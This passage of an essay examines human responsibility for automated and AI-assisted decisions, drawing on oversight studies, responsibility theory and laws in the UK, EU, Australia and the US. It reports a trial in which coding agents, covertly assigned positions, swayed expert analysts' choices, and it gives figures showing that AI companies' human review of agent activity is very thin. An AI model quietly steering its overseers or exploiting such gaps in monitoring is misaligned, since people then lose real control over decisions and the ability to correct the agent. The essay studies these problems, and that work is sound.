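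A better test is to plant mistakes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recommend this for people who check the work of AI agents in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, and note that American airport security already adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. A benefits agency could insert 50 files with obviously wrong recommendations and count how many its officials overrule. The count would probably somewhat overstate how many mistakes they normally catch, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

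### Whether reviewers correct machines

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring people to oversee software. He concluded from earlier research that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies required. They often deferred to software when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right. Green thought the policies could do harm by making faulty software seem safe and letting agencies blame front-line staff for its mistakes. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

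Green's review came before most people had used a language model, but newer studies are not much more reassuring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with help from a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased one, people picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured candidates of one race, people chose those candidates up to 90% of the time.

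*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professionals who specialise in working out causes from data. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to assess an advice scheme for farmers and recommend expanding or ending it. The work involved four choices, each between two defensible options, such as how to measure productivity. A coin toss, which the analysts didn't know about, decided which option each agent would favour. The agents argued for that option honestly and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, had to change their position if the evidence contradicted it.

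The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. We would see the same rate if the agents settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the rest without any influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts supported expanding the scheme to all farms when the agent favoured this, compared with 36% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to expand or end the scheme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mostly through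 earlier technical choices.

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent had not made a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts miss errors. It also covered only one task, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the researchers had instructed the agents to favour an option. An agent without such instructions might argue less firmly, though it could still have preferences. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The trial gives good reason to doubt that assumption,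 and its result is more credible because it comes from the company that sells the agent.

On paper, these analysts met every condition for substantive responsibility. They were experts, had time to think, could reject the agent's advice, and later gave reasons for what they did. The agent may simply have persuaded them. A judge persuaded by a barrister is still responsible for the verdict, but the judge has heard both sides, whereas each analyst's agent argued for only one. An agent that made the best case for each option would leave more of the weighing to the person. Asking people to write down their own view first might help them notice when they change it, although the 60% figure suggests that many would still change it.

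Experience does not reliably protect people either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without automated detection. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with it than without it. In another experiment, manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' judgements as much as students', but the students admitted it, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their own expertise. An official's sincere belief that he made up his own mind is therefore weak evidence that he did.

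Planting mistakes would not reveal the kind of deference seen in the farming trial, because neither option there was wrong. An agency could test for it by giving officials copies of the same borderline file with different recommendations. If their decisions mostly followed the recommendations, the software would be determining the outcome of those claims.

### When a score is the decision

Courts face a similar problem when a company says a person made the final decision. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender in Germany had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA's software calculates a score that predicts whether someone will repay. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it gave only a general description and said the details were a trade secret.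 It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender was free to ignore the score.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would lose the law's protection, because the credit agency could say it hadn't made the decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

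This is a sensible way to deal with nominal involvement, because it depends on what settled the matter rather than who signed the letter. In the benefit case, the firm that supplies the software might count as the decision-maker if officials nearly always follow its scores. But the ruling leaves open how much reliance counts as "strongly". A lender who agrees with 98% of scores might be copying them, or might consider every application and usually reach the same conclusion.

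### The moral crumple zone

Nominal involvement can also harm the person whose name is on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

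*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room seemed to show that it was closed. The light indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators received much of the blame, though they had misjudged the reactor's state partly because their instruments misled them.

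In a harder case, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software couldn't recognise her as a pedestrian because she wasn't near a crossing. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

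Vasquez was at fault, since she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had assigned her to spend hours watching a system that almost always works, a task people do badly. The company had more control over the risk than she did. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that if operators are not at fault, accountability may move to designers who failed to understand the system properly. When operators and designers are both at fault, it would be fairer for them to share the blame in proportion to what each could have done to prevent the harm.

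The same principle applies to an official who has only a few seconds to review each claim and wrongly refuses one. If his managers set a target that made reading the files impossible, they should answer for the mistake more than he does. Including him in the process may have prevented a responsibility gap only by providing someone convenient to blame.

### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

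In a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues divide AI companies' own research into carrying it out, reviewing it and making the important decisions. They think companies are close to handing the first task to AI agents and are quickly handing over the second. People still set the general direction of research and make the main decisions about whether to go ahead, such as whether to release a model. *rTaste* (2026) similarly cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

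Direct human review is already rare. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that humans review less than 0.01% of all agent activity at the companies that publish figures. Reviewers also cannot always act quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

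Pistillo and colleagues say it is unclear which decisions companies will reserve for people, however capable agents become. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of reserved decisions, which might include starting large training runs, deploying a model inside the company and weakening the supervision of agents. They also want companies to report whenever an agent makes a reserved decision, and to test approvers with deliberately flawed proposals.

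A list makes a broken promise easier to notice, but the tests matter at least as much. An executive who approves a release may know only what is in a summary of safety results, and an agent may have run the evaluations and written the summary. She can be responsible for the release without reading millions of records, because deciding whether a model is safe enough is a different task from checking everything it did. But she needs some evidence that doesn't come through the agents, people who can tell her what the summary omits, and the ability to delay a release without losing her job.

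### How a committee can reach a result that nobody chose

Committees often make important decisions, which can leave it unclear who is responsible even if every member does the job properly. Suppose a panel of three hears a disability claimant's appeal. Under its rules, it must refuse her the benefit if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| Panel member | Can she sit for long enough to work? | Can she travel to work? | Can she keep regular hours? | Would this member refuse the benefit? |
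|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules require a refusal |

All three members think she should have the benefit, but the panel refuses it, as in Pettit's case of the committee that cut pay. Any member could have prevented this, given how the others voted, but only by answering no to a question when they believed the answer was yes.

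Under the strict test in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it regardless of what anyone else did. No panel member could have prevented the refusal, because the other two could always outvote them, so by this test nobody is responsible for it.

The panel could close the gap by making each member the sole judge of one question. Ana would decide whether the claimant can sit long enough, Ben whether she can travel, and Carla whether she can keep regular hours. Any of them could then prevent a refusal by answering no. But if all three answered yes, each would be responsible for one finding and none would have judged the claim as a whole. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call this fragmentation.

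In 2018 Braham and van Hees proved that for committees of this kind, a procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmentation must let one person determine the result. Roughly, if someone must always be responsible for the whole result, that person needs control over every part of it. Under their test, which is looser than Jiang and Naumov's, people can be responsible if they didn't take the action that was most effective in preventing the outcome.

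The proof covers procedures in which everyone votes at the same time on fixed criteria, as Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, so not every group decision faces the same choice. Acting in turn can help. In one of their examples, a dance team needs a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. They also describe an earlier result of Naumov and Tao about procedures in which people act over several steps and know what has already happened. Such a procedure avoids gaps only if, however events unfold, one person can at some point settle the outcome either way. That person can vary from case to case. An appeal panel could therefore discuss a claim together and then appoint one member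 to decide it and write the reasons.

Under the strict test, having people decide in turn doesn't always make one of them responsible. In many American states, a death row prisoner can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor can't overrule it, so the governor isn't responsible for the execution. By the strict test, the board isn't responsible either, because the governor might have refused clemency even with its support. This seems to be a fault in the test. The board could have decided otherwise and can be asked why it didn't, which is enough to make it answerable for its refusal.

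Jiang and Naumov offer a different solution, which they call higher-order responsibility. Someone who could have guaranteed that there would be no gap is responsible for the gap itself. The board could have done this by supporting clemency, because the governor would then have had the final say and been responsible for a refusal. They prove that when people each act once and in turn, someone is always responsible for a bad outcome at some level. Similarly, a head of department who leaves every claim to software is responsible for the fact that nobody judged the claims.

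### Organisations as responsible parties

Holding the panel or the whole agency responsible may seem simpler. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argued that an organisation can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge the reasons for and against each option, and can act on that judgement. He thought that holding only individuals responsible would let people organise themselves so that nobody had to answer for the harm they did together.

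This is convincing for decisions about policy. A benefits agency can compare software with officials, give reasons for its choice and change it when the evidence changes. It can also apologise, pay the arrears and correct its procedures even if the official who refused a claim has retired.

But an organisation doesn't feel guilt, and other people usually bear its punishment. A fine on the benefits agency would come out of public money and might leave less for claimants. Holding only the agency responsible could also protect a manager who knowingly set impossible targets. She and the agency can both be responsible, just as two people can both be to blame for the same accident.

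An organisation also can't consider a claimant unless someone in it does, so it can't provide substantive human responsibility by itself.

The appeal panel is in a better position, since three people did consider the claimant. It could add a final vote on whether to refuse the benefit, and all three members would vote against refusal. The claimant would have a decision that every member was prepared to defend, but the panel would have to explain to the next claimant why it had granted the benefit to someone it had found able to sit, travel and keep regular hours.

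## How laws decide which decisions need a person

The claimant whose appeal goes to a panel has a legal right to a hearing by three people. Legislators and courts were deciding who must make which decisions long before computers could make any of them. Each of their rules depends on a view of how a decision differs from others, though they often don't state it.

### Acts that nobody else can do

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets a court make many decisions for an adult who can no longer make them, such as selling her house. But nobody can use the Act to consent to marriage or sex on her behalf, or to vote for her. A marriage or a vote is supposed to express the person's own choice, so these limits apply even when someone else would choose well for her, as with a marriage that would clearly be good for her.

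Laws are often less strict about who carries out a choice than about who makes it. A British voter who will be away on polling day can appoint a friend to vote on her behalf, and Montana lets both members of some couples send stand-ins to their wedding. In each case the absent person has already decided. But the friend could secretly vote for a different candidate, which is a good reason to forbid proxy voting, as many countries do.

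Wills are somewhere in between. Under English law, a man who can't hold a pen can direct someone to sign his will in his presence, but he can't authorise an agent to decide who inherits. If he loses the capacity to make a will, a court can make one for him. Perhaps the law allows this for wills but not for marriage because property has to go to somebody when its owner dies, while marriage is optional.

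### Decisions in a minister's name

British statutes give ministers far more powers than they could exercise in person. In 1943 a company called Carltona challenged an order to requisition its factory, because an official had made the decision on behalf of the commissioners who held the power. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge, and Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Under the Carltona principle, officials may normally decide in the minister's name, and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

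The workload argument applies at least as well to software as to officials. But Lord Greene also relied on "responsible officials" doing the work, and a program is not an official. For benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 settled the matter by allowing a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. So that Act, at least, would not stop a British agency from refusing the woman with the spinal condition without anyone reading her claim.

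The Carltona principle has limits. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams twice tried to escape and received sentences of 18 months and three years. In 2009 he learned that a government lawyer had advised in 1974 that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each detention himself. There was no evidence that he had considered Adams's. In 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the detention was unlawful and quashed both convictions.

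Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, relied mainly on the wording of the law. One paragraph let the Secretary of State make a detention order if it appeared to him that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Another let a junior minister sign an order "of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr saw no reason for the law to separate making an order from signing it if a junior minister could do both.

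He also thought that the power to keep someone in custody indefinitely without trial was so grave that it was probably meant for the Secretary of State alone. The work was manageable, since a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, had considered every order himself. By contrast, the courts had allowed junior ministers to decide how long prisoners serving mandatory life sentences must stay in prison before anyone could consider releasing them. There were 274 such cases in 1990.

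The gravity of a decision was therefore relevant but not decisive. Courts had also let junior ministers extend a suspect's detention and send a released prisoner back to jail. In a 1976 case about winding up a company, the judge had gone further and treated gravity as legally irrelevant. He pointed out that a faulty breath test could lead to an innocent driver's arrest, yet the minister did not have to approve the equipment personally. Lord Kerr thought this went too far, but he used gravity mostly as evidence of what Parliament had intended.

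The ruling required the Secretary of State, whom the law had named, to make the decision himself. For all we know, the junior minister read the file carefully, could have refused to sign and was ready to defend the order in Parliament. An independent commissioner later reviewed the case and decided that Adams should stay in detention. Neither of them could stand in for the Secretary of State. The best justification for such a strict rule may be that it limits the use of the power. A Secretary of State who has to consider every detention himself can't blame a subordinate and has time to consider only a limited number of cases.

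### Parliament's response to *Adams*

The ruling alarmed defenders of the Carltona principle. In *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, a paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, Ekins and Sir Stephen Laws urged Parliament to reverse it. Parliament did so in section 46 of the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*, which treats junior ministers as having always had the power to make the orders.

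Hilary Benn, then the Northern Ireland Secretary, told MPs that the Northern Irish courts had found this change unlawful too, according to Westminster Brief's *Interim Custody Orders*. In January 2026 MPs approved an order removing parts of the 2023 Act. *Westminster's Legacy Two-Step*, a post on the critical blog rationals, reports that the order repeals section 46 and that up to 400 former detainees might claim a total of more than £20 million. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach calls for ‘continued progress’ on NI legacy law* (2026) reports that in May the Supreme Court allowed the government's appeal over parts of the Act. Ministers still plan to replace the Act.

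The replacement is the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill. The government said in November 2025 that clauses 89 and 90 would treat any custody order made by a junior minister as the Secretary of State's own. In a statement published in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), it said the clauses would correct an "erroneous interpretation" by the court. MPs passed the bill by 330 to 178 in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026). By early December it had passed its second reading in the House of Lords, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

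If the Secretary of State never considered Adams's case, Parliament cannot change that fact by passing a statute, though it can decide who is entitled to compensation for what happened in 1973.

### Whether a letter is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a letter that nobody read before it went out could be a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which he asked the tax office to cancel. An official keyed some details into a template, and the system sent out a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a sum described as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time.

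The tax office later said that the taxpayer still owed most of the interest. The official testified that he hadn't read the letter, didn't know how the sentence about interest had got into it, and hadn't yet made up his mind.

All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that someone has reached and an outward act that expresses it. Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

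The third judge thought they would become more common. He wrote that the usual idea of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He reasoned that if the official had dictated a letter and signed the typist's faulty version without reading it, the tax office could not have disowned it, and he saw no reason to treat a template differently. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little chance of success.

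The majority's test is a little like a requirement of substantive human responsibility, since it depends on whether anyone considered the matter. In this case, though, the test helped the institution that had failed to do so. If it were applied to a fully automated refusal, a claimant might have no "decision" to challenge. The majority did not go that far, and accepted that their test might not suit every legal issue. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article about the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

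The dissent is more convincing. If the law expects an official to think before deciding, a citizen should have grounds to complain when the official does not, and the agency should not be able to use that failure as an excuse.

### What American administrative law adds

American law puts less weight on which person decides than on the limits and procedures that bind that person. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to this law for rules about delegating decisions to AI. Congress gives power to agencies that know more about their subjects than it does and may pursue their own aims. Caputo thinks people who delegate to AI face the same two problems.

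When Congress gives an agency power, it has to include an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and it must be especially clear when granting power over questions of major importance. Courts then check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave the reasons it actually relied on, even though they may be unable to tell whether a technical decision was correct. Agencies must usually also invite the public to comment on proposed rules. Caputo suggests similar conditions for AI. For example, an AI might propose the level of risk at which a company should test its systems more thoroughly, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

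The procedural rules are probably more useful to copy than the intelligible principle, which the Supreme Court has used to strike down laws in only one year, 1935. The demand for genuine reasons is harder to apply to AI. An agency's officials can testify about why they acted, but a language model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that research on the inner workings of AI could eventually give better assurance that stated reasons are genuine than we get from people. Until it does, requiring software to give reasons may produce explanations that are merely plausible.

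### Europe's rule for automated decisions

*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, often in guidelines on AI ethics. Europe has had binding rules for much longer. A French law of 1978 forbade courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile when making these judgements, but not as the only basis.

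The French criterion was the kind of judgement involved, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, mainly uses the size of the decision's effect. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has "legal" or "similarly significant" effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. An official note to the regulation gives the refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment as further examples. The article also covers decisions that require no judgement, such as when software refuses a pension to someone who is too young, because these have legal effects too.

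An organisation may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For many loans and online services, Article 22 therefore works more like a right to contest a decision than a ban on automated ones. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information.

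A company can also avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends, because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. The Court of Justice made this harder when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in itself.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a lender that could easily employ someone to read applications may struggle to show that automation is necessary, so the change would weaken the article most in cases like this.

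### Oversight of systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems rather than individual decisions. It classes some uses as high-risk because of the danger they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include selecting job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits, scoring people's credit and helping judges to apply the law.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers need to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not generally require a person to decide each case or even look at it. An overseer of the benefits software could meet them by monitoring error rates and intervening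 when something looked wrong.

A far more specific rule covers systems that identify people from a distance by their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border work is exempt, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

The Act's duties for most of the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices that other EU safety laws already cover.

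### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules still cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, but they now generally let organisations use software to make them, provided they tell the people affected and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules.

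The old restriction largely survives for decisions that use sensitive data. It would cover the woman with the spinal condition, because nobody could assess her claim without her medical records. To refuse her by software alone, the agency would need either her explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision (the 1998 Act might well be one) and a substantial public interest in using the data. Even then, she could ask for an official to intervene. Someone refused a phone contract has less protection. This is a sensible result, but privacy is a strange reason for it, because the claimant wants an official to read her medical records.

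### Risk scores and prison sentences

American courts have considered a case in which a judge read a computer's assessment of a defendant before sentencing him. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him as highly likely to reoffend, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years. Loomis objected that he could not check the score because the program's maker treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on groups could not support a sentence for an individual.

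In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Judges could consider a COMPAS score, but not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. They also could not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. Judges had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence, and the report containing the score had to carry written warnings about the program's limits.

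The court's criterion was the defendant's right to an individual sentence based on accurate information, but its answer relies heavily on the judge. She can read a score that rates a man as dangerous, sentence him severely and then explain the sentence by his criminal record, without noticing that the score influenced her. The analysts in the farming trial may also have been influenced without noticing. Loomis's trial judge said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, but he could hardly know that.

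The French rule of 1978 avoids this problem by barring judges from basing a judgement even partly on personality profiles, but it also gives up any accuracy the profiles might add. The EU's AI Act is closer to Wisconsin's approach. It allows tools that assist judges, but its preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

### Treatment, dismissal and therapy

American states have also written rules for particular decisions. A California law that took effect in 2025 forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may make that judgement, after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Refusing claims in batches, as Cigna's doctors did, would be very unlikely to meet this requirement. The ban targets decisions that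 go against the patient, so insurers can probably still use software to approve care quickly.

California adopted a weaker requirement for workplace decisions in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and expressly excludes spam filters.

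The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags her as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't use the result to dismiss her. This is a useful check on the facts. But if she had missed the days without permission because her child was ill, a reviewer could confirm the absences without asking whether she deserved to lose her job.

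The employer must tell a dismissed worker that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and must give her someone to contact. If she asks, it must also describe the data about her that the system used. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the penalty is $500 per violation. Prosecutors can sue under the law, but workers can't do so directly, and a union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement. Once someone shows that the employer used software, the employer must show that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof may be the law's most useful feature, since an employee rarely knows how her manager reached a decision.

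The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Losing a job is often worse than failing to get one, which is some reason to treat dismissal differently. But an applicant may never learn that software rejected her, so she is less able to protect herself than a dismissed employee.

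Illinois went further in 2025 by barring anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The professional must also review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

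The Illinois law restricts the conversation as well as the decisions that come out of it. One reason may be safety, since a chatbot could give dangerous advice to someone in crisis. But safety alone wouldn't explain why the law makes no exception for a chatbot that proved safer than therapists. Legislators may also have thought, like many people in surveys, that therapy should come from a person, or they may have wanted to protect therapists' jobs. California's approach to medicine is more permissive. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, a new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement but allows it to advise.

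### Where the laws disagree

| Rule | Decision class | Apparent criterion | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Capacity Act (England and Wales) | Marriage, sex and voting | The choice must be the person's own | Choose for herself |
| *Adams* (UK) | Detention orders under a 1972 law | The law's wording, the gravity of the power and a manageable workload | As Secretary of State, consider each case himself |
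| *Pintarich* (Australia) | Cancelling interest on a tax debt | A decision normally needs a conclusion | Reach a conclusion and express it |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions about individuals | Legal or similarly significant effects | Make the decision, or often just be available to review it where an exception applies |
| AI Act (EU) | Listed high-risk uses | Danger to health, safety or rights | Oversee the system and be able to override it |
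| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Solely automated decisions about individuals | Significant effects, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Intervene when the person asks |
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Sentences that follow a risk score | The right to an individual sentence | Give independent reasons for the sentence |
| Insurance law (California) | Refusing, delaying or changing care | Clinical judgement | As a clinician, consider the patient's history and circumstances |
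| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal | Probably the loss of a livelihood | Corroborate the software's result |
| Therapy law (Illinois) | Therapy | Safety, or the value of a human therapist | Conduct the therapy and approve any plan |

These laws differ on when a person must act. In California, a clinician must consider the patient before an insurer refuses care, while a British company can let software refuse someone a loan and involve a person only if the applicant objects. In *Adams*, later review by a commissioner could not make a detention lawful when the wrong person had ordered it.

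The laws also differ on whether people can give up the protection. Article 22 lets an individual consent to an automated decision, and SB 947 lets a union agree to one for its members. But a client in Illinois can't agree to have a chatbot as her therapist, even if she can't afford a human one. Whether consent should be enough depends on whether the rule exists only for the sake of the person it protects. The same is true for a defendant who would prefer to have a machine decide the case.

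None of the laws properly explains what the person is supposed to add. It is odd to require an official for the sake of accuracy without checking whether officials make fewer mistakes than the software. Providing a person only for those who complain is also odd if the aim is respect. Legislators may have good political reasons to leave the aim open, because people who want different things from a human decision can still vote for the same bill.

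When lawmakers don't state why a person must review a decision, whoever applies the law has to work out how thorough the review must be. Suppose a manager in California spends five minutes confirming an employee's absences. That is enough if the purpose is to catch false data, but the manager has much more to do if the purpose is for someone to judge whether the employee deserves to lose her job.

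## Weighing responsibility against accuracy, speed and cost

A manager who spends an hour judging whether an employee deserves to lose her job can't spend that hour on other work. In an office that decides disability claims, time spent on one claim usually keeps another claimant waiting. Delay and error affect people as well as budgets. A claimant who waits six months for a correct decision may lose her home, just as she might after a wrongful refusal.

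The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has trouble with both speed and accuracy. A senior VA technology official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. At the time, 600,000 claims were pending, four-fifths of them at the evidence-gathering stage. The department introduced software to help with that stage in December 2021. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the department counted about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in the 2021 fiscal year and 329,000 in 2026. The VA denies that the software causes errors, and part of the rise is probably due to a 2022 law that widened eligibility and brought in more claims. Even so, having an official decide a claim does little to help a veteran if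 the official never sees the record that would have proved it.

Automation doesn't always save time either. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that approves some treatments in advance. Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

### Three ways to weigh a responsible person

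Some people treat human responsibility as a fixed requirement for certain kinds of decisions. On this view, software should never sentence anyone, however accurate it becomes, just as a court should never convict a defendant without hearing him, however strong the evidence. The best argument for this view is that a requirement is easy to give up once it can be traded against other benefits. The agency that would save money by dropping the requirement is often the one that estimates its value, and an exception looks sensible in almost any single case. A court may not be able to tell which defendant most needs a hearing until it has heard him.

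If a country requires a human judge to decide every sentence but has too few judges, defendants wait in jail. Legislators who want such a requirement have to fund enough judges or limit it to a short list of decisions.

Others count a responsible judgement as one value among several. This fits how people treat most things they care about, including their own safety. They will accept some risk for a shorter journey, but not for a trivial saving. This view explains why someone might accept a few more mistakes, but not many more, to have an official decide whether to refuse a person benefits. It also helps two people who reach different answers find out whether they disagree about the error rate or about how much a human judgement is worth.

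The remaining view is that a responsible person is valuable only for the results they produce. Huq's case against a general right to a human decision comes close to this. His reviewer in The Regulatory Review adds that many people might prefer an automated system to a human one that treats them perfunctorily or keeps them waiting for years. The strongest point in the view's favour is that a less accurate official wrongly refuses more people, who are harmed so that everyone else can have a human decision. Someone who holds this view can still support keeping officials who catch mistakes or notice unusual circumstances, and the reviewer makes an exception for fundamental choices about values.

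The letter of condolence is harder to explain this way, because if only the friend's feelings mattered, a writer who secretly used software would do as well as one who wrote the letter personally.

### A formula for the middle view

If a responsible judgement is one value among others, a simple rule says when to pay for it. Keep a person when

V > C + D + (human error rate − machine error rate) × L

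where V is the value of a responsible judgement, C is the cost of the review, D is the cost of the delay and L is the loss from each error.

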